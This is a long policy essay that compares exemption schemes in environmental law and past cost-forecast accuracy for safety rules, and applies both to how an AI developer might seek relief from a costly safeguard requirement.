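Few of the AI rules described so far set a fixed limit that a developer would need an exemption from. Industrial polluters do face such limits, and many ask for exemptions. An exemption lets a named firm or plant miss a standard that still binds others, usually for a limited time, whereas the EU's postponement of its AI duties applies to all the firms they cover.

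Four schemes grant exemptions on different grounds. The American president can exempt plants from limits on toxic air pollution. The EPA can exempt small oil refineries from a biofuel quota. European authorities can relax emission limits for unusual plants, and the countries in an ozone treaty let some farmers keep using a banned pesticide. The biofuel exemptions depend most directly on a firm's finances, though the quota is not a safety rule.

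### A firm that simply cannot pay

Under the first round of national limits in American water law, a company could not win an exemption by showing that it had no money. The EPA set limits for each industry based on the "best practicable" technology, and it allowed a variance, or individual exception, for a plant whose circumstances differed fundamentally from those the agency had studied. It would not count an owner's inability to pay. Stone and coal companies sued, and an appeals court ordered the agency to consider each applicant's finances.

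The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order without a dissent in *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Assn* (1980). Congress had already told the EPA to consider cost when setting an industry's limit, and had expected some plants to close. A variance for plants that could not afford the limit would have excused many of those that most needed to clean up.

So a quarry could apply if something odd about its site made it pay several times the normal cost, but not if it couldn't afford the normal cost.

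Congress was more lenient about the stricter limits that came later. *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association*, a law-journal comment on the case, notes that an owner could get relief from these limits by using as much technology as it could afford and making "reasonable further progress" towards ending the pollution. Ability to pay therefore counted only above the first level of protection, much as cost counts only above the safety floor in nuclear law.

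### Exemptions by email

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from a toxic-air standard for up to two years, and renew the exemption, if the technology to meet the standard is "not available" and the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. The section doesn't mention cost. No president used it before 2025, according to Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), written by a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions. Carmakers made a similar argument about technology in the 1970s and won a one-year suspension of exhaust limits.

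In March 2025 the EPA announced that companies could ask for an exemption by email until the end of the month. Truthout (2026) reported that hundreds of companies did so. ProPublica's *Trump exempted some of the biggest polluters from air quality rules* (2026) drew on 3,000 pages of the emails. In one, the manager of a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and supplies bitcoin mining wrote that cheap compliance was important "for the security of the United States". President Trump approved the request 11 days later. The White House did not consult the EPA's scientists, and it seems to have refused few requests.

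By October 2026, Trump had exempted 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to the New York Times investigation *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026). The table lists their industries.

| Industry | Facilities exempted | Share of the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power plants | 71 | About a third |
| Chemical plants | 50, then 70 from July 2026 | About a quarter at first |
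| Sterilisers of medical equipment | 40 | Nearly half |
| Copper smelters | 1 | One of two |
| Coke ovens, which make fuel for steelworks | 11 | All |
| Taconite (iron ore) processing | The whole industry | All |

Much of the evidence that the technology was available comes from the plants and the EPA. Just Security reports that some of the coal plants and sterilisers had filed emissions data showing they could already meet the new limits. Many of the duties Trump waived for chemical plants needed no new equipment. NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump* lists more frequent leak checks and a ban on delaying repairs. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke plants would not face "significant immediate compliance challenges", but six weeks later Trump determined that the technology they needed was not available.

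NRDC is a party to the lawsuits and presumably chose its strongest examples. But Lipton and Joselow reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents and also found that the equipment was readily accessible and that the industry gave little detail to support its claims about national security.

The proclamations also stretched the legal test by stating that the technology the plants need to comply "does not exist in a commercially viable form." A filter that works but is expensive might count as commercially unviable, so the wording makes cost relevant under a section of the law that does not mention it.

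KBIA's *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits* (2026) reports the White House's defence that the rules could have shut plants down or made them buy expensive equipment that still failed to meet the limits. That may be true of some plants, but nobody required them to show it with test results or letters from suppliers. Ameren, which owns a large coal plant at Labadie, Missouri, told the station that the exemption saved its customers from paying for work that "ultimately proved unnecessary". The work became unnecessary because the EPA repealed the tighter mercury limits in February 2026, which does not show that the plant could not have met them.

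### Can anyone challenge the president's decision?

Environmental groups have sued over the exemptions for coal plants, chemical plants, coke ovens, sterilisers and taconite processors. In its brief, *Government Response Plaintiff Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government argues first that the Clean Air Act bars courts from reviewing the president's decision. If the government is right, courts cannot enforce the two conditions that section 112(i)(4) sets for exemptions.

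Twelve groups filed the coal case in June 2025. Judge Paul Friedman paused it in September because the EPA was reconsidering the mercury rule, and in November he refused to restart it. The EPA told the court in February 2026 that it had taken final action on the rule, and the docket lists the case as stayed from March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*.

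A judge joined the other four suits to settle the legal questions they share, and the parties filed their main arguments by late May. *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump* (French and Coombe, 2026), a case summary updated in late October, listed the steriliser suit as ongoing, with no relief granted.

The mercury repeal also made the two-year limit on the coal exemptions pointless, because a plant's operator has a reason to buy equipment before an exemption expires only if it expects the rule to still exist then. Lipton and Joselow describe how the exemptions gave Trump time to fill the EPA with appointees who had lobbied for the industries they now regulate, and who then began weakening the rules. Earthjustice, a group of environmental lawyers, argues in its complaint about the coke ovens that Congress explicitly prohibited this kind of delay while the EPA reconsiders a rule.

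The harm from the exemptions is harder to trace. In April 2026 an exempted steriliser near Richmond, Virginia, leaked 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, although its state permit allows only 400 pounds a year. But a faulty valve caused the leak, and the new monitoring was not required until 2027, so the accident might well have happened without the exemption.

### Small refineries and the biofuel quota

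The Renewable Fuel Standard requires American refiners to blend a set volume of biofuel, such as ethanol, into their products each year or buy credits from companies that have blended more than required. The EPA may temporarily exempt a small refinery for "disproportionate economic hardship". A refinery petitions for one year at a time and submits its own evidence. The agency then consults the Department of Energy and considers that department's study of small refineries and "other economic factors" (EPA, 2026).

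Congress did not define hardship, so whether a refinery wins an exemption depends heavily on the agency's view of how fuel markets work. In 2022 the EPA found that refiners pass the cost of credits on to their customers, and on that reasoning hardly any refinery could qualify. Suppose credits add 10 cents to every refiner's cost for a gallon of fuel, so the market price rises by 10 cents. A refinery that sells 500 million gallons a year then spends $50 million on credits and earns $50 million more from its sales. The quota has caused it no hardship, and an exemption would give it $50 million.

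A refinery could reply that the price in its own region rises by only 7 cents, which would leave it $15 million short. Its sales records would help to settle whether that is true.

From August 2025 the agency granted most petitions.

| Date of decision | Petitions | Full exemption | Partial exemption | Denied | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 28 | 7 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
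| 3 August 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 231 | 84 | 102 | 33 | 12 |

About four in five small-refinery petitions won at least a partial exemption. The refineries' finances probably did not change enough in three years to explain the swing since 2022, so most of it must come from the EPA's new approach. The figures come from the Renewable Fuels Association, *Renewable Fuels Assn Says EPA Taking "Reasonable" Approach to Small Refinery Exemptions*; Neeley (2025), *EPA Grants RFS Small-Refinery Exemptions*; Heller (2026), *EPA allows new exemptions from biofuel mandate*; and Biofuels Digest (2026), *EPA grants dozens of SREs to dismay of biofuels industry*.

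The half exemption is part of that approach. According to Fuels Market News, the EPA says that some refineries prove partial hardship and would have received nothing under the Energy Department's 2011 study. Partial relief for partial hardship seems sensible, but it also gives the agency an easy way to avoid deciding whether the hardship is real.

Outsiders cannot tell which happened in a given case. EPA publishes its general method but puts its reasoning about each refinery in confidential appendices. Refineries have a fair reason to keep some figures from their competitors, and EPA does see those figures. But an ethanol producer who suspects that a refinery recovered its costs cannot check whether it did.

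Late decisions weaken the scheme further. The August 2025 batch of decisions went back to 2016, and relief that arrives nine years late cannot have kept a struggling refinery open in 2016. The EPA once took this point into account when it refused 54 petitions for the years 2011 to 2018, partly because many of those refineries had already complied in full (Zimmerman, *RFA Pleased Gap Year Petitions Being Denied*).

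The scheme makes the cost of exemptions to others visible. The August 2026 exemptions covered 1.76 billion credits, and the EPA said it would propose adding the whole volume to what refiners must blend in 2026 and 2027. Other refiners would then pay for the exemptions, which gives them a reason to oppose weak petitions. By July 2026 the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the 2025 decisions.

### Unusual plants in Europe

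The Industrial Emissions Directive, the EU's main law on pollution from large plants, bases emission limits on the best available techniques. A technique counts as available only if the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking its costs and advantages into account. The EU therefore considers ordinary costs when it sets the limits, and a plant can't cite them again when it applies for its permit.

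A plant can still ask its national or local authority for a derogation, the EU's word for an exemption from part of a law. It has to show that meeting the limit would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth because of its location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics. The authority must put its reasons in the permit, where the public can read them, and it may not allow significant pollution.

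Suppose a filter costs a typical glassworks €1 million a year and prevents €2 million of damage. One glassworks stands on a cramped site and would have to move a building to fit the filter, which raises the cost to €8 million. It has a good case for an exemption, because its site raises the cost to four times the benefit. A glassworks with an ordinary site and heavy debts has no case, which is close to the result in *National Crushed Stone*.

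Few plants seem to apply for exemptions. AMEC, a consultancy that surveyed national authorities, counted requests in seven industries, including glass, steel, cement and oil refining. At most about 12% of plants in any of these industries applied, and authorities rejected some of the requests. One would expect few requests if the limits already allow for normal costs, though it could also mean that inspectors are lenient in other ways.

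European authorities have struggled with the word "disproportionate", as British ones have with "grossly disproportionate". *Experience of Derogations from IED BAT-AEL's*, by IMPEL, a network of environmental regulators, reports that authorities found it hard to carry out the cost-benefit analysis and to decide when a cost was out of proportion. Two plants with the same problem could get different answers in different countries. An EU impact assessment, *Impact of Shortlisted Measures*, considered requiring a standard method for comparing costs and benefits, and setting a time limit on derogations. Without a time limit, the cramped glassworks could keep its exemption for years after rebuilding half the site for other reasons.

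### Methyl bromide, one year at a time

Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored goods, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to phase it out by 2005, except for treating traded goods against pests (quarantine and pre-shipment uses) and for "critical uses" that the treaty's members approved.

The members agreed the test for a critical use in 1997. Losing the gas must threaten to disrupt a market significantly, and the user must have no technically and economically feasible substitute. The test therefore considers the cost of the alternative. Users must also have cut their use and emissions as far as feasible, be unable to rely on existing stocks, and be working on alternatives.

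A farmer must apply through the government, which nominates a use and an amount. An independent technical panel with specialists on methyl bromide reviews the nomination, and the treaty's members then decide how many tonnes to allow for a named year. A country must also report its existing stocks when it nominates a use, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Methyl bromide*.

The first exemptions were large enough to make the ban look ineffective. Down To Earth (2004) reported that industrialised countries received exemptions for more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005 and then another 2,600, and for over 11,700 tonnes for 2006, with 3,000 more provisionally. The 2005 total was more than half of the United States' 1991 baseline, which *Other Regulatory Information*, an archived American web page, gives as 25,528 tonnes.

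By 2024 only one country held a critical-use exemption, and it had filed its accounts for the year, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. At their meeting that year, the treaty's members noted "significant reductions" in nominations by many countries.

The design of the scheme probably helped reduce critical uses. A country had to apply again for each year, name an amount, account for what it had stored, and face specialists who knew which substitutes other growers were using. But substitutes might have improved anyway. The quarantine category also has no phase-out date, so we cannot tell from the fall in critical uses how far total use fell.

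### What separated credible pleas from weak ones

| | Toxic air | Small refineries | EU plants | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the claim | The White House, without the EPA's scientists | The EPA, with the Energy Department | The authority that issues the permit | An independent technical panel |
| What the public can read | About a page of general statements | The method, but no refinery's figures | The reasons for each plant | The panel's reports and the members' decision |
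| How long relief lasts | Two years, renewable | One compliance year | No common limit under the 2010 law | A named year |
| What the applicant must account for later | Nothing specific | Nothing specific to the hardship | The limits in its permit | The amount used and the stocks left |

Independent technical review seems to matter most. Engineers can check whether a technology is really unavailable, and the toxic-air exemptions went wrong when nobody did. The best evidence is usually a similar plant that already meets the standard, or the applicant's own emissions data. A panel that reviews every application will notice when one grower claims to have no substitute but another in the same climate has switched.

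An expiry date limits exemptions only when the next application is harder to win than the last. Refinery exemptions end every year, but refineries can petition again for the next. Applications got harder to win for methyl bromide, whose users had to show that they were working on a replacement.

When regulators publish their reasons, rivals, neighbours and courts can catch a bad decision. Publication doesn't guarantee a good one, since European authorities published their reasons and still disagreed about what "disproportionate" meant. Outsiders can't judge the reasoning in the confidential refinery appendices, even if it is excellent. A regulator could publish the ratios that decided a case, such as the share of cost the refinery recovered through prices, and keep the refinery's contracts and customers secret.

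Access to a firm's accounts matters when the firm pleads hardship, but hardly at all when it claims the technology doesn't exist. In its emails, industry often mixed the two claims, asking for relief from a technical standard because of the expense. An application form that made each firm choose one ground and prove it would have exposed many of the weak requests.

Four schemes are too few to prove any of this, and they differ in more than their procedures. The toxic-air exemptions came from an administration that wanted to weaken the rules. A panel of specialists might not have stopped the administration, but it would have left a public record for a judge to compare with the president's decision.

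### What an AI developer would have to put in its application

Suppose a regulator requires all four developers in the earlier example to install the full $200 million safeguard. The smallest, with $5 billion in revenue and $200 million in profit, asks for an exemption.

Under the rule in *National Crushed Stone*, an AI developer could not win an exemption by using its accounts to show that it can't afford a safeguard. It would have to show that its models differ fundamentally from those the regulator studied, for example because the safeguard depends on a component that its models lack.

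If section 112(i)(4) were applied as Congress wrote it, the developer would have to name the part of the safeguard that it cannot obtain. It would need records of its engineers' attempts and evidence that no supplier or rival has a working version it could use. If the three larger companies already run the safeguard, the plea looks hopeless, unless they keep the technology to themselves. In that case the developer may really be unable to obtain it, and a licence would be a better remedy than an exemption. The developer would also have to identify a government service that depends on the model and would stop without the exemption. A general statement that the country needs strong AI companies would not meet the test, though judging by the 2025 emails, it might win an exemption anyway.

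The refinery scheme suits this developer best. The safeguard costs each large company 0.5% of its revenue. If all four raise prices by 0.5%, the small one earns an extra $25 million but must still cover $175 million of the cost itself, which would leave it with $25 million in profit. It could fairly call that disproportionate. Its application would need to include its accounts, its prices and some evidence of how much its customers would pay. With a full exemption, it would pay nothing for the safeguard and could still charge the higher price, so it would be $25 million better off than without the rule.

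Partial relief would be a better answer. The lighter safeguard costs $50 million and reduces risk by four-fifths as much as the full one. After the price rise, the developer would keep $175 million of its profit. But the regulator could not copy the other half of the refinery scheme, in which rival refiners can blend the missing biofuel. Rival developers cannot make this company's model safer by spending more on their own models, though they could help pay for its safeguard.

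European authorities would ask what is unusual about the developer. In version A (10,000 deaths), the safeguard costs about three times the $65 million of harm it prevents each year. But that is true for all four companies, so it is an argument against the standard rather than grounds for a derogation. If an odd design raised one developer's cost to $800 million, or 12 times the benefit, that developer would have a case. It would have to publish the comparison and explain whether it chose the design before or after it knew about the rule. In version B (a million deaths), the benefit is $6.5 billion, and even ten times the normal cost would be less than a third of that.

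An application modeled on those for methyl bromide would cover one use for one year. If the safeguard includes a filter that blocks legitimate questions from vaccine researchers, the developer might ask its government to nominate an unfiltered version of its AI model for 500 named researchers and 2 million questions in 2027. It would have to show that no filtered model, including a rival's, can do the work, and that its own older models, the closest equivalent to existing stocks of methyl bromide, can't either. It would also need to keep the number of users as low as possible, log their questions, and pay engineers to build a filter that lets the research through. For 2028 it would have to apply again and report how many of the 2 million questions the researchers had used.

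## How industry cost forecasts compared with what safety later cost

A developer that says a safeguard costs too much is usually making a forecast, because nobody knows the real cost until companies are using it. Researchers have compared some past forecasts by polluters, employers and regulators with what firms later spent. Most were wrong by a wide margin. More were too high than too low, and industry's forecasts were further off than regulators'.

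### What the reviews counted

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared agencies' cost forecasts with outcomes for 28 rules, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace hazards. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. According to the study's 1999 working version, they searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for cases, then kept a rule only if an agency had forecast its cost and someone, usually an independent researcher, had later estimated the actual cost in some detail. They called a forecast accurate if the outcome fell within its stated range or within 25% of it. They left out industry's forecasts because firms have a motive to exaggerate.

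A rule's total cost is what everyone subject to it pays combined. Its unit cost is the cost of, for example, removing one ton of pollution or equipping one car. In the working version, which covers 25 rules, unit-cost forecasts were too high for 12 rules, too low for 6 and accurate for 7. Rules from state and foreign agencies account for much of that imbalance. Among EPA and OSHA rules, the forecasts were too high for six and too low for six.

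Those two agencies still tended to overestimate total cost, because their rules led to less clean-up than they had expected. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to meet a limit on coke-oven fumes. They spent between $5 million and $7 million. A major reason was that they had not fully complied, so the rule also did less for the workers than expected.

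Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, looked at ten reviews that compared forecast costs with actual costs. In every one, forecasts that were too high outnumbered those that were too low. The consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett wrote the oldest for the EPA in 1980. It checks both industry and EPA forecasts of equipment spending under the same five 1970s rules, so the two can be compared directly. In 1997, the economist Hart Hodges focused on industry's forecasts. OMB reviewed regulators' forecasts in 2005, and a team led by Michael MacLeod did the same for eight British rules in 2006.

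| Whose forecasts | Review | Rules compared | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's | Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett | 5 | 4 | At most 1 |
| Mainly industry's | Hodges | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Regulators' | Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett | 5 | 3 | At most 2 |
| Regulators' | Harrington and colleagues | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| Regulators' | OMB | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| Regulators' | MacLeod's team | 8 | 5 | 2 |

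In 11 of Hodges's 12 cases, the forecast was more than double the later cost. But Harrington and colleagues point out that some of his "outcomes" were later forecasts. Nine of OMB's rules also came from Harrington and colleagues' review, so the table contains less independent evidence than it seems to. OMB's more even result is a reason to doubt that regulators exaggerate by much.

In 2014 the EPA also published studies of five of its own rules, issued between 1995 and 2005. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, included relevant cases from that work in a review of 28 studies covering 13 EPA rules. Two of the three work at the EPA. The review included only peer-reviewed studies published since 2000, and all three warn that the rules are not typical, partly because rules about fuel are overrepresented.

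The 28 studies gave enough evidence to judge the estimate of total cost for only three of the 13 rules. It was probably too high for two and about right for the third. The estimate of unit cost was probably too high for four rules and too low for two, at least for some of the firms. The firmest finding is that companies complied with ten of the 13 rules differently from how the EPA had expected.

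### A good forecast can be too high most of the time

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that these counts do not prove that regulators are biased. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of costing $50 million and a 10% chance of costing $550 million. The average is $100 million, so an agency that forecasts $100 million is unbiased, yet its forecast will be twice the actual cost nine times in ten. Real costs may well follow this pattern, because a rule's cost is the product of several uncertain numbers, such as the cost for each plant and the number of plants, and occasionally all of them will be large.

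Averaging the ratio of forecast to outcome is misleading too. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 will be either twice the outcome or two-thirds of it. Those ratios average 1.33, so the forecast looks a third too high even though it equals the average cost.

Simpson then took 18 rules with usable figures and fitted a line that predicts the later cost from the forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased, the slope should be 1. He got 0.95, plus or minus roughly 0.17, which is consistent with either no bias or costs about a fifth below forecast. Eight of the 18 rules were Dutch, and Dutch forecasts were unusually good. Individual forecasts ranged from a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost, and Simpson sees this spread as a bigger problem than any bias.

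Simpson's argument needs a few rules whose costs far exceeded the forecast. Harrington and colleagues found hardly any. In the working version, only two rules, both fairly small, had a total cost above the forecast, and overestimates were more common among the larger rules. This counts somewhat against Simpson, though expensive surprises are rare by definition and a sample of 25 rules may be too small to include one.

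Skewed costs could in principle explain industry's forecasting errors too, but not why industry's forecasts are less accurate than the regulator's for the same rules. Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found this in the 1970s. A 2002 comparison of estimates for the EPA's fuel and vehicle rules, which Simpson also describes, found that the EPA's estimates tended to be closer to actual price changes than industry's.

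### Vinyl chloride and cotton dust

In January 1974, B. F. Goodrich told federal health officials that several workers at its plastics factory in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. The workers had been breathing vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC. Page and Munsing note in *Occupational Health and the Federal Government* that one factory had four deaths in five years, while the whole country averaged about 21 a year.

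In 1974, OSHA proposed to limit workers' exposure to vinyl chloride gas to one part per million. One of its consultants argued that the industry could not achieve this and estimated that even looser limits would cost around $100 million a year. OSHA adopted the strict limit anyway later that year. Researchers at the Wharton School afterwards estimated that it cost about $20 million a year. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a process that stripped the gas out of the plastic, which reduced workers' exposure and improved production. The overestimate suited the industry, although it came from OSHA's own consultant.

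In the 1990s, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of Congress, examined several OSHA rules, including the one on vinyl chloride. OTA chose which rules to examine, so they do not represent everything OSHA did. Harrington and colleagues give the figures.

| Rule | OSHA's forecast | OTA's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | $1 billion in total | $228 million to $278 million |
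| Cotton dust in textile making, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead, 1978 (equipment only) | $150 million | $20 million |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year |
| Platforms for work on high buildings, 1989 | A saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a $0.6 million saving and a $0.4 million cost |

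The large gaps in the table have different explanations. The textile gap arose partly because companies were replacing old machinery to compete with foreign mills, and the new machines made less dust. OSHA had also overestimated how many workers the rule would affect. The rule still worked, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) reports that disabling lung disease fell from 20% of the textile workforce to about 1%.

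The lead rule was cheap because smelters and other plants relied mainly on protective gear and hygiene rather than the better engineering OSHA had expected them to install. In 1994 the air still contained more lead than the rule allowed, which makes the rule weaker evidence that industry can comply cheaply.

### Cars and power stations

Carmakers won their delay in the 1970s, but California set new exhaust limits for them in the 1990s. In 1990 the state's air regulator forecast that low-emission technology would add $170 to the cost of a car. By 1994 it had lowered its forecast to $114, while the industry's estimate was $788. The regulator surveyed the actual cost in 1998 and found it was $83. The industry had forecast more than nine times the actual cost, and the regulator's 1994 forecast was about 40% too high.

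The comparison between $788 and $83 is imperfect because the regulator itself ran the survey that supported its position, and consultants who studied the same standard got a very different result. The two disagreed mainly about indirect costs, so some of the gap may come from counting different things.

The choice of comparison matters even more for the best-known case, the American limits on sulphur dioxide from power stations. A 1990 law required stations to hold a tradable allowance for each ton they emitted. Industry had forecast costs of up to $1,500 a ton. When Harrington and colleagues wrote, allowances were selling for about $150, and people cited the tenfold gap as proof that such forecasts are worthless. Dallas Burtraw, an economist who studied the market, thought a fair comparison was between a forecast of $250 and a price of about $125.

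The forecast of total spending was about right. The consultants' study most relevant to the law predicted $450 million to $860 million a year for the first phase, and two later studies estimated $726 million and $832 million for 1995. Companies had built expensive equipment early and saved the spare allowances for later. Depending on the figures used, the forecast for this law was ten times too high, twice too high or accurate.

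### Why forecasts come out too high

Regulators get most of their cost data, directly or indirectly, from the industry they are about to regulate. According to *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper that an outside commenter sent to OMB, the data are often confidential, so nobody can check them, and agencies extrapolate from very small samples. Firms also have a reason to exaggerate the costs they report.

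Much of the error may be unintentional. Before a rule is final, a company has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting it, because the rule may change or disappear. If asked what compliance would cost, it quotes the price of equipment already on the market. Its engineers start looking for something cheaper once the rule is binding. Similarly, an AI developer asked about a monitoring requirement might quote the price of running its largest model over every conversation, without having tried a smaller one.

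Regulators have their own reasons to estimate costs on the high side. Many laws require them to show that firms can comply, so they estimate the cost of a technology that already exists. Firms can usually comply some other way and will use that technology only if nothing cheaper is available, so the estimate is closer to a maximum than to an average. OSHA overlooked low-formaldehyde materials that foundries could already buy. The EPA expected most car factories to install equipment to treat toxic vapour from their paint shops, but at the plants that researchers surveyed, companies mainly changed the paint, which was much cheaper.

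Agencies are also more likely to correct a cost estimate that is far too low than one that is far too high, because industry complains about low estimates and nobody has the same interest in pointing out high ones. Agencies often soften a rule just before they issue it and don't always update the estimate. A study of twelve EPA rules, which Harrington and colleagues cite, found that all twelve had changed during drafting in ways that saved money.

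Innovation is the usual explanation for cost forecasts that turn out too high, and it explains a good deal, but it takes time, which is a point in industry's favour. When countries were negotiating to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, which later replaced one of those chemicals in car air conditioners. Most new American cars used it after 1991. A 1986 forecast by the research organisation RAND put the cost of the phase-out too high, but companies had spent two years looking for substitutes while governments drafted the rule. Harrington and colleagues suspect that the cost of such a rule would be nearer to the original forecast if a government imposed it immediately. A company that wins a delay by complaining about cost may therefore make its complaint seem exaggerated later.

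The accuracy of a forecast also seems to depend on the rule's design. Forecasts were too high for seven of the eight rules that used prices or tradable permits. These rules let each firm find its own cheapest way to comply, which is hard for outsiders to predict. But economists like to study such rules, so the sample may include too many of them.

### When costs run over

In 1988 the EPA estimated that banning aldicarb, a pesticide, would cost farmers $135 million. It correctly predicted which substitutes they would use but greatly overestimated how well those would work. Only about 15% of aldicarb went on potatoes, yet a virus that spread through the potato crop may alone have caused more than $100 million in losses. The agency let some places use aldicarb again.

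The cost forecast for the American biofuel quota went wrong in a similar way. When the EPA issued the 2010 version of the rule, it expected large amounts of fuel to be made from grasses and farm waste. That technology never reached commercial scale, and refiners had to use more expensive fuels instead. The EPA had also assumed that petrol would cost almost twice as much as ethanol by 2022, which would have made the quota save money, but the two prices stayed close.

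Both forecasts assumed that something untried would work. A regulator that requires an AI safeguard still at the prototype stage would be making much the same assumption.

Government projects usually cost more than planned, and so have many nuclear plants. Harrington and colleagues attribute the contrast with safety rules to incentives. An agency and its contractor both want a project to go ahead, and neither gains from drawing attention to rising costs. Regulated firms, however, have interests opposed to the agency's, and they protest loudly if its cost estimate is too low. By the same logic, a developer might underestimate the cost of a safety programme it wanted its board to approve, and overestimate the cost of a nearly identical one that a regulator wanted to impose.

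If compliance is harder than expected, some firms don't comply, and total spending can fall below the forecast even though the unit cost is above it. This is roughly what happened with lead, where OSHA underestimated the unit cost and overestimated the total.

The reviews count what firms paid to buy and run equipment, but leave out managers' time and the products that firms postponed or abandoned. Some economists who have modelled the whole economy estimate that the long-run cost of regulation is 30% to 50% higher than direct spending. The gap could be larger for AI because of delay. If a developer forecasts that a month of extra testing will cost it $300 million in lost sales, the reviews offer almost no evidence about whether that forecast is too high or too low.

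### Hours of paperwork under a California rule

Agencies are also poor at estimating paperwork, and here critics usually say the official figure is too low. California requires many companies that handle personal information to assess the risks to people's privacy, including when the companies use software to make important decisions about people. The state's economists talked to people in the industry and estimated that a company would need 120 hours for the first year's assessment, or $6,768 at $56.40 an hour.

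In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) prompted three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Claude and Grok gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. All three chatbots' estimates for later years exceeded the official 18 to 36 hours. Rinehart concludes that official projections may be too optimistic.

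Rinehart is right that official paperwork estimates are unreliable. He cites a 2018 GAO review of 200 of them, which found one as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high. But his own figures don't show whether California's estimate was too high or too low. Nobody compared the chatbots' answers with the hours a real company had worked, so he is only comparing forecasts. The chatbots' answers also differed more from each other than from the state's estimate, ranging from 90 to 580 hours with the official figure in between. They may reflect companies' public complaints about compliance in the chatbots' training data. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers as a gut check.

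He repeated the exercise on a proposed federal rule closer to frontier AI. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department wanted developers of advanced models to report to it every quarter. It estimated that reporting would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Trade associations told the department that its figure was far too low.

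Even 1,140 hours would cost about $170,000 at the $148 an hour that Rinehart quotes for outside security consultants, a negligible expense for a frontier developer. The same error could matter to a small company that had to prepare the California assessment, which is a reason to check the estimate against actual time sheets after the first year.

### How far to discount a developer's forecast

A regulator has good reason to distrust an industry forecast that no outsider has audited, but no good basis for dividing every such forecast by three or five. Suppose the invented developer forecasts that its full safeguard will cost $200 million a year. The table shows what the safeguard would cost if that forecast were as far off as some earlier ones. The safeguard prevents $65 million of harm a year in version A (10,000 deaths) and $6.5 billion in version B (a million deaths).

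| Earlier forecast | Forecast divided by outcome | Cost of the AI safeguard on that basis | Worth its cost in version A? | In version B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest of Simpson's 18 | 0.2 | About $970 million | No | Yes |
| Total cost of the first phase of sulphur limits | About 1 | $200 million | No | Yes |
| Vinyl chloride | About 4 | $50 million | Yes | Yes |
| Carmakers on low-emission cars | 9.5 | $21 million | Yes | Yes |

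In version B, the safeguard would still be worth buying if the forecast were wrong by any of these amounts in either direction, so a regulator can stop arguing about cost and examine the developer's claims about risk. In version A, the safeguard becomes worth buying if the forecast is more than about three times too high. Industry forecasts have been that far off, but as far as anyone knows, not consistently enough for a regulator to assume an error of that size.

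Simpson, citing OMB, notes that nobody can check the cost forecast for a rule that was never issued. If some forecasts were accurate and persuaded regulators to drop a ruinous rule, every count above omits them.

Regulators should be slower to dismiss a high cost forecast when a safeguard is unlike anything firms have built before. PVC makers and textile mills had decades of engineering experience, and in several of the cases where safety proved cheap, a substitute or a better machine was already in development. Screening chatbot conversations is similar enough to existing software that a developer's high forecast deserves suspicion. Reading a model's intentions from its internal workings is more like making fuel from grass, and a regulator that assumed innovation would soon make it cheap could be badly wrong.

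A regulator can also plan to measure what a rule actually costs. Fraas and colleagues recommend that an agency plan its later study when it adopts the rule, including which data it will need, because researchers who start years afterwards usually cannot get the data. For an AI safeguard, this would mean requiring developers to record what they spend on it in staff, computing and delay, separately from other work. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), a post on a law blog, suggests leaving firms free to choose how they comply, and notes that regulatory schemes often provide relief when costs turn out much higher than expected. The invented developer's regulator could require the safeguard now and promise to reconsider if audited spending on it passed $400 million a year. The developer would then have to have its spending audited to get relief, and would have much less to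 gain from a high cost forecast.

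## What safety costs AI developers, and whether they can pay

A regulator needs to know what a developer already spends on safety before it can judge the developer's cost forecast. The best public figure is still from Anthropic, which reported that 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

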